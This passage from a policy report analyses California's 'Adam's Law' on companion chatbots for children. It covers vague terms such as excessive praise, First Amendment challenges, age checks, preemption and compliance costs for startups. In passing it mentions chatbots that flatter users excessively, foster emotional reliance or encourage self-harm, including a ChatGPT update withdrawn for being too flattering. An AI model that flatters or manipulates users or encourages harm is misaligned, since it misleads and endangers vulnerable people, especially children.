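Still, sensible teachers disagree about praise, and this phrase is the hardest of the five to defend because it depends on a matter of degree, regulates what a chatbot says, and can be the basis for a family's lawsuit. The risk to operators is smaller than this suggests, since a family must prove actual harm and one gushing compliment is unlikely to cause any.

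**Emotional support.** Adam's Law can't sensibly forbid all emotional support, because its crisis protocol requires "timely in-service support". The word "encouraging" is best read as covering replies that steer a child towards the chatbot in preference to other people. The offer to the boy is probably acceptable once, particularly if the chatbot also asks who else he could talk to, but it would be much harder to defend at the end of every conversation.

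Legislators added this phrase in August, after the committees had recorded the main objections. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained that a related rule against discouraging breaks didn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith interactions. That complaint applies to this phrase too. Some child safety groups had wanted a clear ban on simulated intimacy, which would have been stricter and possibly easier to follow.

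**A reasonable child.** In April 2026 the Chamber's coalition told the Senate privacy committee that companies, auditors and courts would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react, even though children's resilience varies with their age, needs and support at home. The Children's Advocacy Institute also opposed the draft, because it thought California should protect children from more than just severe harm.

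The wording is best read as referring to an ordinary child of about the user's age. Courts similarly decide whether a child was careless by comparing her with others of her age and experience. The wording also avoids a defect of the Design Code, since an operator doesn't have to predict how its most fragile user will react. On this reading, retiring the character probably doesn't cause a covered harm, because most 13-year-olds would get over it fairly soon.

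This part of the definition therefore protects fragile children less, though they may need it most. But the disputed phrase about a reasonable child may not matter for the worst outcomes, because suicide, self-harm and starvation are physical harms, and the part of the definition on physical harm doesn't include that phrase.

Defenders of the phrase "reasonable measures" usually argue that courts apply reasonableness standards every day. Juries decide whether a driver or a toy maker took reasonable care, and no statute lists every precaution in advance. They say an operator should likewise take the precautions a careful company would, given how likely and serious the harm is and what prevention would cost. Excessive praise in one of every 200 long conversations might be tolerable, but encouraging self-harm at that rate would be alarming. Objections to the phrase come mainly from people who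 want stricter rules, such as John Bennett, who supported SB 300.

The everyday use of such standards is a good but not conclusive argument for "reasonable measures". California made a similar argument in the case over its Design Code, which allowed some uses of data if they were in "the best interests of children". The state pointed out that family courts apply this standard all the time. Smith answered that a family court has one child before it and a full record of her circumstances, while a company must decide in advance for every child who might use its product.

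Reasonable measures are also harder to define when the behavior they are meant to prevent is vague. An operator knows what it means to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, but it is much less clear what counts as disproportionate praise.

An update counts as a **substantial modification** if it "materially changes" the chatbot. The July committee analysis records no objection to that phrase, because the draft at that time required a risk assessment every year. The annual duty was heavier, but it was clearer than a test that depends on the word "materially".

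The phrase is best read as judging an update by how much it changes the chatbot's behaviour towards children, not by how much engineering it took. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it had made the model too flattering. An update like that should count even if the company considers it routine, but a change in warmth that testers can barely detect should not. An operator could reduce the uncertainty by running the same tests before every update and doing a full assessment when the results move by more than a set amount. A court would probably tolerate more vagueness in this phrase than in the rule on flattery, because the phrase governs when a company must do paperwork.

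### Who will define the terms?

Adam's Law as enacted seems to give the Attorney General no general power to define these terms. Even the June draft would have allowed regulations only on audits. The Attorney General is writing detailed rules on age checks under SB 976, but chatbot operators will get no comparable rules on flattery.

Judges will therefore have to define the terms case by case, and the first cases may not come for a long time. The Attorney General could publish informal advice in the meantime, but it wouldn't bind a court, a district attorney or a family.

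The way Adam's Law is enforced strengthens the complaint about arbitrary enforcement. The Attorney General alone enforced the Design Code, but many local prosecutors can sue under Adam's Law, and the penalties they win go to their offices. Two prosecutors could read "excessive" differently, and each would have a financial reason to prefer the broader reading. Including a rulemaking power in the law would have been an easy way to reduce this problem.

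### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech by companies. If a law restricts speech because of its message, the government must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test, called strict scrutiny, is hard to pass. Laws that don't depend on the message face a milder test, called intermediate scrutiny. Adam's Law's list of harmful replies depends almost entirely on what a chatbot writes, so strict scrutiny could apply if a chatbot's output counts as speech.

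The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that defence, writing that she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeals court could rule on the question, and a Florida trial judge's ruling doesn't bind courts in California.

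Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the state can regulate AI that operates on its own. They relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the link between a system's output and any human's choice to express something. Unlike a programmer who writes a fixed message, a company that trains a language model doesn't choose the model's sentences and often can't predict them.

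The committee also quoted Eugene Volokh and colleagues, legal scholars who think a model's output can express people's ideas if they craft it carefully. Adam's Law requires operators to shape their chatbots' replies in detail. On the scholars' view, the better an operator does this, the more plausibly it can claim the replies as its own speech.

Users may have the stronger claim. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a commentator, Branum, who emphasised people's freedom to receive information. Without some protection, Branum argued, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. This argument is persuasive because, although a chatbot has no more rights than a printing press, a government that could censor either at will would control what people read. Courts will probably find some way to protect chatbot output,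 at least when adults ask for it.

The committee's staff also argued that the bill mostly covers content that a human adult would be liable for saying to a child. That is true of sexual abuse material and probably of encouraging suicide, but not of flattery. An adult can legally praise a child's bad poem or claim to understand the child better than anyone else does.

If chatbot output is speech, courts may well strike down these milder items. Branum compared the chatbot suits to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that children have speech rights too and that the state hadn't proved the games caused harm. California would need good evidence that a chatbot's flattery harms children. The Stanford research on sycophancy would help its case, but it measured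 how people behaved after a quarrel, not serious harm to children.

The state could answer that a game presents the same story to every buyer, while a chatbot adapts to one child and may talk to her every night. It could also point out that operators need only take reasonable measures. These arguments are credible, but they would have to persuade a court applying its most demanding test.

### Notices, advertising and time limits

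The notices are easier to defend. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its April analysis that the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" to prevent confusion. A notice that a chatbot is artificial clearly fits that description. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is more open to challenge, because suitability is a judgement. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws*, a commentary by lawyers, suggested that SB 243's disclosures might draw this kind of challenge.

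NetChoice is testing similar arguments in its lawsuit over AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media. It objects to making companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes. However, social media warning labels make health claims that companies dispute, while chatbot operators are unlikely to dispute that their products are chatbots.

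Advertising gets less protection than most other speech, and the state can restrict truthful advertising if it has a substantial interest and designs the restriction carefully. The Senate Judiciary Committee compared an advertisement inside a chat to learning that your best friend was paid to recommend a restaurant. It also thought the advertising limits avoided the Design Code's vagueness because they name the forbidden practice and don't depend on whether it might be detrimental to a child. The enacted version still names the practice it forbids and doesn't use that test.

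Limits on time, memory and notifications don't depend on what the chatbot writes, so they would probably face the milder test. TechNet's complaint about breadth would still matter, because a law fails even that test if it burdens much more speech than it needs to. The daily limit is an obvious target, though the state would reply that a parent can lift it.

### What the Design Code rulings mean for Adam's Law

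The Ninth Circuit has ruled on the Design Code twice, in 2024 and in March 2026. Several of the provisions it considered resemble parts of Adam's Law.

| Design Code provision | Ninth Circuit's decision | Closest part of Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers services that children are likely to use | Not blocked; NetChoice hadn't shown that it depends on content in every case | Covers companion chatbots |
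| Risk reports | Blocked on First Amendment grounds | Risk assessments before release |
| Age estimation, or privacy protections for everyone | Not blocked; sent back for more facts | Age checks, or children's protections for everyone |
| Limits on data use, based on detriment and best interests | Blocked as vague | Limits based on listed purposes |
| Ban on manipulative designs that lead to detriment | Blocked as vague | Ban on manipulative designs in the required controls |

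The last two rows favour California. Adam's Law doesn't require a company to decide whether its use of data is detrimental to a child, the question the court found too vague.

The risk reports are a bigger problem for the state. The Design Code required companies to assess how their data practices might expose children to harm, considering factors such as harmful content. The court held that this regulated the companies' speech, and in its 2026 opinion it noted that it had previously called the duty to give an opinion on "material detriment to children" "vague and onerous". NetChoice could win on this point without a separate analysis of each business because the duty raised the same problem for all of them. An operator could make a similar argument against Adam's Law, which requires every company that admits children to write about psychological harm.

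Adam's Law has some protection that the Design Code lacked. It asks for test results, methods and the research consulted, so an assessment should look more like a laboratory report than an opinion. Operators also assess their own product, while the Design Code made many companies assess material other people had posted. If a court decides that chatbot output isn't speech, most of the objection disappears. Otherwise, a trade association would be wise to challenge the assessment requirement first.

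The definition of a companion chatbot could also create a legal problem. In the Design Code case, the court noted that whether the law covered a service could depend simply on how many children used it. By contrast, California's chatbot laws exclude video game characters based partly on whether they can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Those are topics of speech, and several federal trial courts elsewhere have objected to social media laws whose coverage depended on the kind of content a site carried. California could fix this by rewriting only the video game exclusion.

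NetChoice lost much of its case because it brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a rule for everyone, not just for one company. Since *Moody*, a challenger must show that a rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Design Code might cover ride-sharing, ticketing and fitness services, and NetChoice hadn't documented how it would affect them all. A facial challenge to Adam's Law would still be difficult, but companion chatbots are much more alike, so the challenger could describe the market at a manageable length.

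### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The decision gives California limited help, because the Texas law kept children away from material they had no right to see, while most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a child to read.

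The Ninth Circuit read *Paxton* narrowly as well. Smith wrote that the Supreme Court hadn't decided how age estimation in general affects speech, especially when people can use a service without having their age estimated. The Design Code let companies avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children, and the court told the trial judge to consider how much that option reduced any burden.

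Adam's Law offers a similar choice, but an operator that doesn't establish ages must apply the rules on romance, flattery and emotional reliance to adults too. Under the Design Code, a company that chose not to estimate ages could still publish whatever it liked. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a state can't limit adults to reading what is fit for children. California would answer that operators can avoid the restriction by using a signal that the phone already sends. That is probably enough for apps, but less clearly so for chatbots on the web, where there may be no signal.

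The SB 976 litigation also helps the state somewhat. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), another Ninth Circuit panel found the challenge to that law's age checks premature, partly because companies may be able to determine ages in the background without asking users for anything. The panel also rejected the argument that the law's focus on social media made it content-based. Most of SB 976 survived, though the court blocked a default setting that hid like and share counts, according to Ungovr's *California*.

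Companies then filed three narrower suits in November 2025, arguing that SB 976 was unconstitutional as applied to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. A chatbot operator could challenge Adam's Law the same way, and would then need evidence only about its own product.

### How AB 2246 responded

On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed AB 2246, which repeals and replaces the Design Code from 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who co-wrote Adam's Law, also wrote AB 2246 and the original Design Code, so she had followed the litigation from the start.

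The new law, AB 2246, keeps much of the old one. Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the April draft, describes the draft as "omitting and recasting" what the Ninth Circuit had blocked. The court had blocked the risk reports and the rules based on "materially detrimental" and "best interests". It had also blocked a 90-day period for companies to correct violations, because that period was tied to the risk reports. AB 2246 still lets companies choose between estimating ages and protecting everyone, but it now links the estimate to the device's age signal.

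AB 2246 applies to online services that children are likely to use, so it very probably also covers ChatGPT. An operator that admits teenagers will therefore have privacy duties under AB 2246 from January, before most of Adam's Law takes effect.

Supporters of these laws see the court rulings as useful guidance. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, describes the court as having largely rejected NetChoice's attacks. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief defending the Design Code, so the account is optimistic, but the table above supports much of it. But legislators didn't apply the lesson about risk reports consistently. They rewrote the Design Code after a court blocked its reports, and on the same day a new duty to assess risks to children became law in Adam's Law.

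### Lawsuits since September

In early November 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok sued to block AB 1709, the law against addictive social media features that Newsom signed alongside Adam's Law. In its complaint, Meta accuses the state of becoming "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The companies want a ruling before the law takes effect in January.

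Nobody has brought a similar case against Adam's Law, probably for several reasons. Its main duties don't begin until July 2027. OpenAI endorsed it, and the other companies that helped negotiate the text would look awkward challenging it straight away. The trade associations are also busy with the social media laws, which start sooner.

A company that wants to sue could hurt its case by waiting until next summer. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images just five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

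Even a successful suit would probably leave most of Adam's Law in place. The statute provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest still applies. The Design Code had no such clause, and NetChoice and the state are still arguing about which of its provisions can stand without the others.

### Could federal law override California's?

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, but existing federal statutes are probably only a modest threat to Adam's Law. The companies in the AB 1709 cases rely partly on Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, but it fits chatbots poorly because the operator's own system writes the replies. Adam's Law also provides that it doesn't require an operator to do anything that violates federal law.

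President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 can't repeal a state statute, but it told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to draft a proposal for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those that protect child safety. That exception doesn't apply to the task force, so it doesn't formally prevent the Justice Department from suing over Adam's Law, although a suit against a child safety law named after a dead teenager would be an odd political choice.

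Congress has tried to limit state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A late compromise would have exempted child safety laws, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have disputed that phrase for years, probably starting with audits and time limits. As of December 2026, no federal statute appears to have displaced California's chatbot laws.

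If Congress passes a preemption law with a clear exception for child safety, Adam's Law should be fairly secure, because nearly all of it concerns children. SB 243 would be more vulnerable, because from January 2027 its remaining duties will apply to users of every age. An operator could argue that a suicide protocol for adults has nothing to do with child safety.

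## Do the rules weigh too heavily on startups?

Adam's Law is easier on small companies than the draft that startup groups attacked, because operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an outside audit until 2032. Every other duty applies equally to a ten-person company and to OpenAI. Small companies that admit children will spend a larger share of their time and money on compliance than large ones, so many small companies will probably exclude children.

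### The objection

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Assessing a chatbot's risks takes roughly as much work for 3,000 users as for 30 million. One full-time compliance employee would be a tenth of a ten-person company's staff but a negligible share of Google's.

The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would burden startups more than large platforms, in a letter that the Assembly Judiciary Committee quoted in June 2026. Large platforms, the network wrote, have compliance teams "built to manage overlapping laws", and "Little Tech does not". At the time, the bill required a risk assessment and an audit every year, which the network said would impose "disproportionate costs on startups". It also expected auditors to be scarce and expensive, and wrote that a large platform "can buy its way into that market" but most startups "cannot even access it". In July, the Assembly Committee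 on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the network's further complaint that the bill's privacy restrictions were too onerous.

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected more to the detail of the duties. In April the Chamber called the risk assessments "overly prescriptive, product-specific, and recurring". In June it wrote again about the Assembly's twin bill. CalChamber's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026) argues that smaller developers lack the staff to keep reassessing risks against broad standards, and that fear of liability could keep them out of the market even if they act in good faith. Unclear terms make this worse, because a company that can't tell what a rule forbids has to pay lawyers to interpret it. The coalition thought such uncertainty "tends to favor larger market participants".

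### Who is behind these groups?

Large investors and companies provide much of the money behind the objection that the rules weigh too heavily on startups. According to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator lead the American Innovators Network. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023, so it has a direct stake in rules on companion chatbots.

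Member businesses fund the California Chamber of Commerce. Its coalition includes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which, like TechNet, represents some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, fought AB 1064 in 2025 but came to accept SB 243 after legislators trimmed it.

Lima-Strong also reports that in the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying the legislature, Common Sense Media more than $94,000, the computer industry association $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. These sums covered many bills, not just those on chatbots. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on digital advertisements over three months, many of them against AB 1064.

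The American Innovators Network has used much the same argument against three very different bills. Its *Don't Let AB 1064 Stifle Innovation in Tech* claimed that AB 1064 "favors Big Tech over Little Tech". In September 2025 the network also asked Newsom to veto SB 243, arguing that small companies would struggle to absorb the lawsuits. Nine months later it urged legislators to let SB 243 operate before adding to it. The argument may still be right, but its repeated use is a reason to test it against the text that Newsom signed.

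### What the revenue threshold covers

Until 2032, Adam's Law exempts an operator from the whole audit section if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was under $500 million. Such an operator doesn't have to commission an audit, publish a summary or send one to the Attorney General. The exemption removes the cost that the network described in most detail.

The threshold is generous. It depends on sales, so a company that has raised a billion dollars from investors but sells little is exempt. It probably also exempts nearly every company whose main product is a companion chatbot. Because the section doesn't mention parent companies, a large company could try to claim the exemption for a subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

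The exemption ends abruptly. Operators already in the market have until 1 January 2029 for their first audit, and the law sets no later deadline for those whose exemption runs out. On a literal reading, a small operator must finish an audit by 1 January 2032, and a company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2029 would need to finish one by 1 January 2030.

The law will be harder on companies that start after the exemption ends, because it requires a first audit before a chatbot becomes publicly available. From 2032, a startup that wants to admit children will have to pay an auditor before it has any customers, and the auditor will have to report on whether it has "adhered to" policies it has barely used. This requirement does more to keep new companies out than any other part of the law, and the legislature has five years to fix it.

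Adam's Law has no size threshold for age checks, risk assessments, parental controls, interface testing or incident reporting, and families can sue a small operator as easily as a large one. Legislators could have exempted small companies altogether, as they did that summer in AB 1609, the law on customer service chatbots.

The enacted law has lighter duties than earlier drafts for operators of every size. Risk assessments are no longer annual, and operators must test their interfaces every two years instead of every year. CalChamber complained in June that the bill required operators to reduce every risk to children, including risks their assessments hadn't identified, but the enacted law covers only the identified risks. It also no longer counts each missed AI notice as a "discrete violation", so a court is less likely to multiply penalties by the number of missed notices.

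### A ten-person company

Suppose a company in Sacramento has ten employees and $2 million in annual revenue. Its app offers study companions that help with homework, ask about the user's day and remember the answers. They run on another company's language model. The app has 30,000 users, including 3,000 children. The app almost certainly meets the definition of a companion chatbot, so the company is an operator. If the company continues to admit children, it has the duties in the table.

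| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Keep and publish a suicide protocol; post the suitability notice; disclose that the characters are artificial if they would mislead a reasonable person; until the end of 2026, follow SB 243's rules for known minors |
| 1 January 2027 | Establish users' ages, or treat everyone as a child |
| 1 July 2027 | Have the crisis protocol, default settings, parental controls, AI notices, measures against harmful replies, incident reporting and child safety policy in place; follow the advertising and data rules; send the first annual report under SB 243 |
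| Before each new or substantially modified release from 1 July 2027 | Complete a risk assessment and take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies |
| 1 January 2028, then every two years | Test the interface with children and parents |
| 1 January 2032, then every two years | Complete an outside audit |

Some of these duties cost little to meet. Incident reporting may need only a web form, and the child safety policy can be a few pages long. The interface tests must use "representative samples" of children and parents, but the law doesn't set a sample size, so a small company can probably keep the samples small.

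The expensive work is building linked parent accounts, timers and memory controls, and testing how the characters reply to children. The company also doesn't fully control when it must assess its risks. If its supplier replaces the language model, the study companions may count as substantially modified even though the company hasn't changed its own code. It should ask for advance notice of updates, or keep using an older version of the model until it has finished the assessment.

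The company has two alternatives to the full set of duties.

| | Admit children | Exclude children | Treat everyone as a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Required | Required | Not required |
| The 3,000 children | Get the children's version | Lose access | Get the children's version |
| The 27,000 adults | Get the ordinary version | Get the ordinary version | Get the children's version; those the company actually knows to be adults can change the default settings |
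| Parental controls, interface tests and incident reporting | Required | Not required | Required |
| Risk assessments, and audits from 2032 | Required | Not required | Unclear |

Excluding children is the simplest choice. If children pay as much as adults, the company would lose $200,000 a year, a tenth of its revenue. It would also lose any adults who fail the age check or refuse to take it.

Treating every user as a child became an option only in April 2026. The bill originally required every operator to verify ages, and the Senate privacy committee suggested this alternative, according to CalMatters' record of the committee's analysis. The time limits would bother few users of a study companion. But the characters would forget what most users told them the day before, and the app would lose much of its appeal.

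For this company, excluding children is probably the best option unless it plans to sell to families or schools. A startup whose users are mostly children doesn't really have that choice.

The company could also face a penalty of up to $15 million (3,000 × $5,000), or seven and a half years' revenue, for a negligent violation that affected all 3,000 children. A court could impose far less, and would have good reason to if the mistake was minor and the company corrected it quickly. But the maximum rises with the number of children affected, regardless of the company's ability to pay.

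Families will probably sue less often than the network feared. Even under SB 243, the looser of the two laws, a user can't sue over a missing disclosure unless it led to tangible harm, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). But defending a weak case still costs money. Adam's Law lets a family recover its lawyers' fees but doesn't give an operator that wins the same right.

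### How much will compliance cost?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what Adam's Law will cost a company. The legislature's fiscal analyses cover only public spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected that bill to cost it about $500,000 or less. In May 2026 the committee predicted "significant" costs for writing audit regulations under SB 1119 and "major" annual costs for reporting on audits, without giving amounts. The legislature later dropped both tasks. The committee couldn't determine how many operators California has, though it cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

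The only cost figure from opponents concerns audits in Europe. The Chamber's coalition wrote in April that companies subject to the EU's Digital Services Act had spent "millions of dollars" on outside fees. It did not name the companies or cite a source. The figure is also a poor guide to startups' costs, because the EU requires those audits only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in Europe.

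California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is a closer comparison. In a 2019 estimate for the Attorney General, the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research expected companies with fewer than 20 employees to spend about $50,000 each on initial compliance, and those with more than 500 employees to spend about $2 million. That is about $5,000 per employee at a ten-person company and $400 per employee at a company with 5,000 employees.

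For the company in Sacramento, $50,000 would be 2.5% of a year's revenue, which is unpleasant but not ruinous. But this is weak evidence, because the consultants were forecasting and mostly considered privacy notices and requests for personal data. Testing a chatbot's replies to distressed teenagers might cost several times as much, and a company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the chatbot substantially.

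### Do large companies gain?

There is decent evidence that an earlier privacy law hurt small technology companies more than large ones. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the regulation drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half.

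*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised concentration in the supplier market by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

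The GDPR applied to nearly every app that Europeans used, and an app could avoid it only by leaving Europe. A chatbot company can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children, while still keeping its adult customers. So the most likely result is that fewer small companies will serve children, not that fewer will exist. Teenagers would then rely even more on ChatGPT and the other large assistants, whose owners can spread the cost of parental controls over many more users.

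OpenAI's support for the law fits this prediction, since the company had a head start on several of the required features. Forlini names five large companies that took part in the negotiations, but no startups. The network wrote letters on startups' behalf, but that isn't the same as taking part in the negotiations.

There is also evidence that large companies did not want the law as a way to hold back small ones. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent many of the largest companies, opposed the bill for months. They would have had little reason to oppose it if their members had expected to profit from it. The lighter rules for services without children, which Anthropic reportedly negotiated for itself, also give startups the cheapest way to comply.

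So large companies will probably gain some advantage in competing for teenage users, although that doesn't show that any of them designed the law for this purpose. The size of the advantage will depend partly on whether other companies start selling ready-made parental controls and age checks to small operators.

### The case for holding small companies to the rules

The best reply to the startup objection is that a chatbot that encourages a girl to starve herself does the same damage whatever the size of the company that built it. Safety laws rarely exempt small manufacturers completely for the same reason. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission lets very small toy makers skip outside laboratory testing for some of its rules, but their toys must still meet the safety standards. Adam's Law makes a similar distinction between the safeguards and the outside check on them. The revenue limit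 for the toy makers is a little over $1 million, so California's exemption covers companies hundreds of times larger.

Small companion apps may also be among the riskiest. The Senate privacy committee described a market with several leading companies and "thousands of knockoffs". Small operators have fewer people to test their chatbots, attract less attention from journalists, and may build on freely available models with the safeguards removed. The lawsuit over the 9-year-old on PolyBuzz alleges that the app had no age verification.

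However, no study seems to have compared the safety of small and large operators' chatbots. The best-known deaths involved ChatGPT and Character.AI, which is roughly what one would expect given how many people use them. If small apps are more dangerous, the audit exemption covers the companies that most need an outside check.

Supporters can also point to provisions that reduce the work. An operator may write one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, so a company that offers 50 characters on the same model probably doesn't need 50 assessments. An operator may also reuse an assessment made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. These provisions help large companies at least as much as startups. A startup with one product has no assessments to combine and is less likely than a global platform to have one made under another law.

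Age signals from phones and computers are more useful to a startup, because it doesn't have to build its own age check. CalChamber, which opposes the law, wrote that relying on the existing system "removes the unnecessary burden and cost" of creating a second one. But a startup that launches only on the web won't receive the signal, so it will have to pay for another kind of age check or treat everyone as a child.

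These replies justify applying the safeguards to small companies, but not the sudden end of the audit exemption in 2032 or a threshold based on revenue rather than the number of children who use a chatbot. A free companion app with a million child users and hardly any income is exempt from audits today, while a large software company with 200 child users is not. A threshold based on child users would direct audits to where more children are at risk and still exempt the company in Sacramento.

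Without a new law, the Attorney General could help small operators by publishing a sample risk assessment and a set of test conversations, so each startup wouldn't have to pay a lawyer to write its own.
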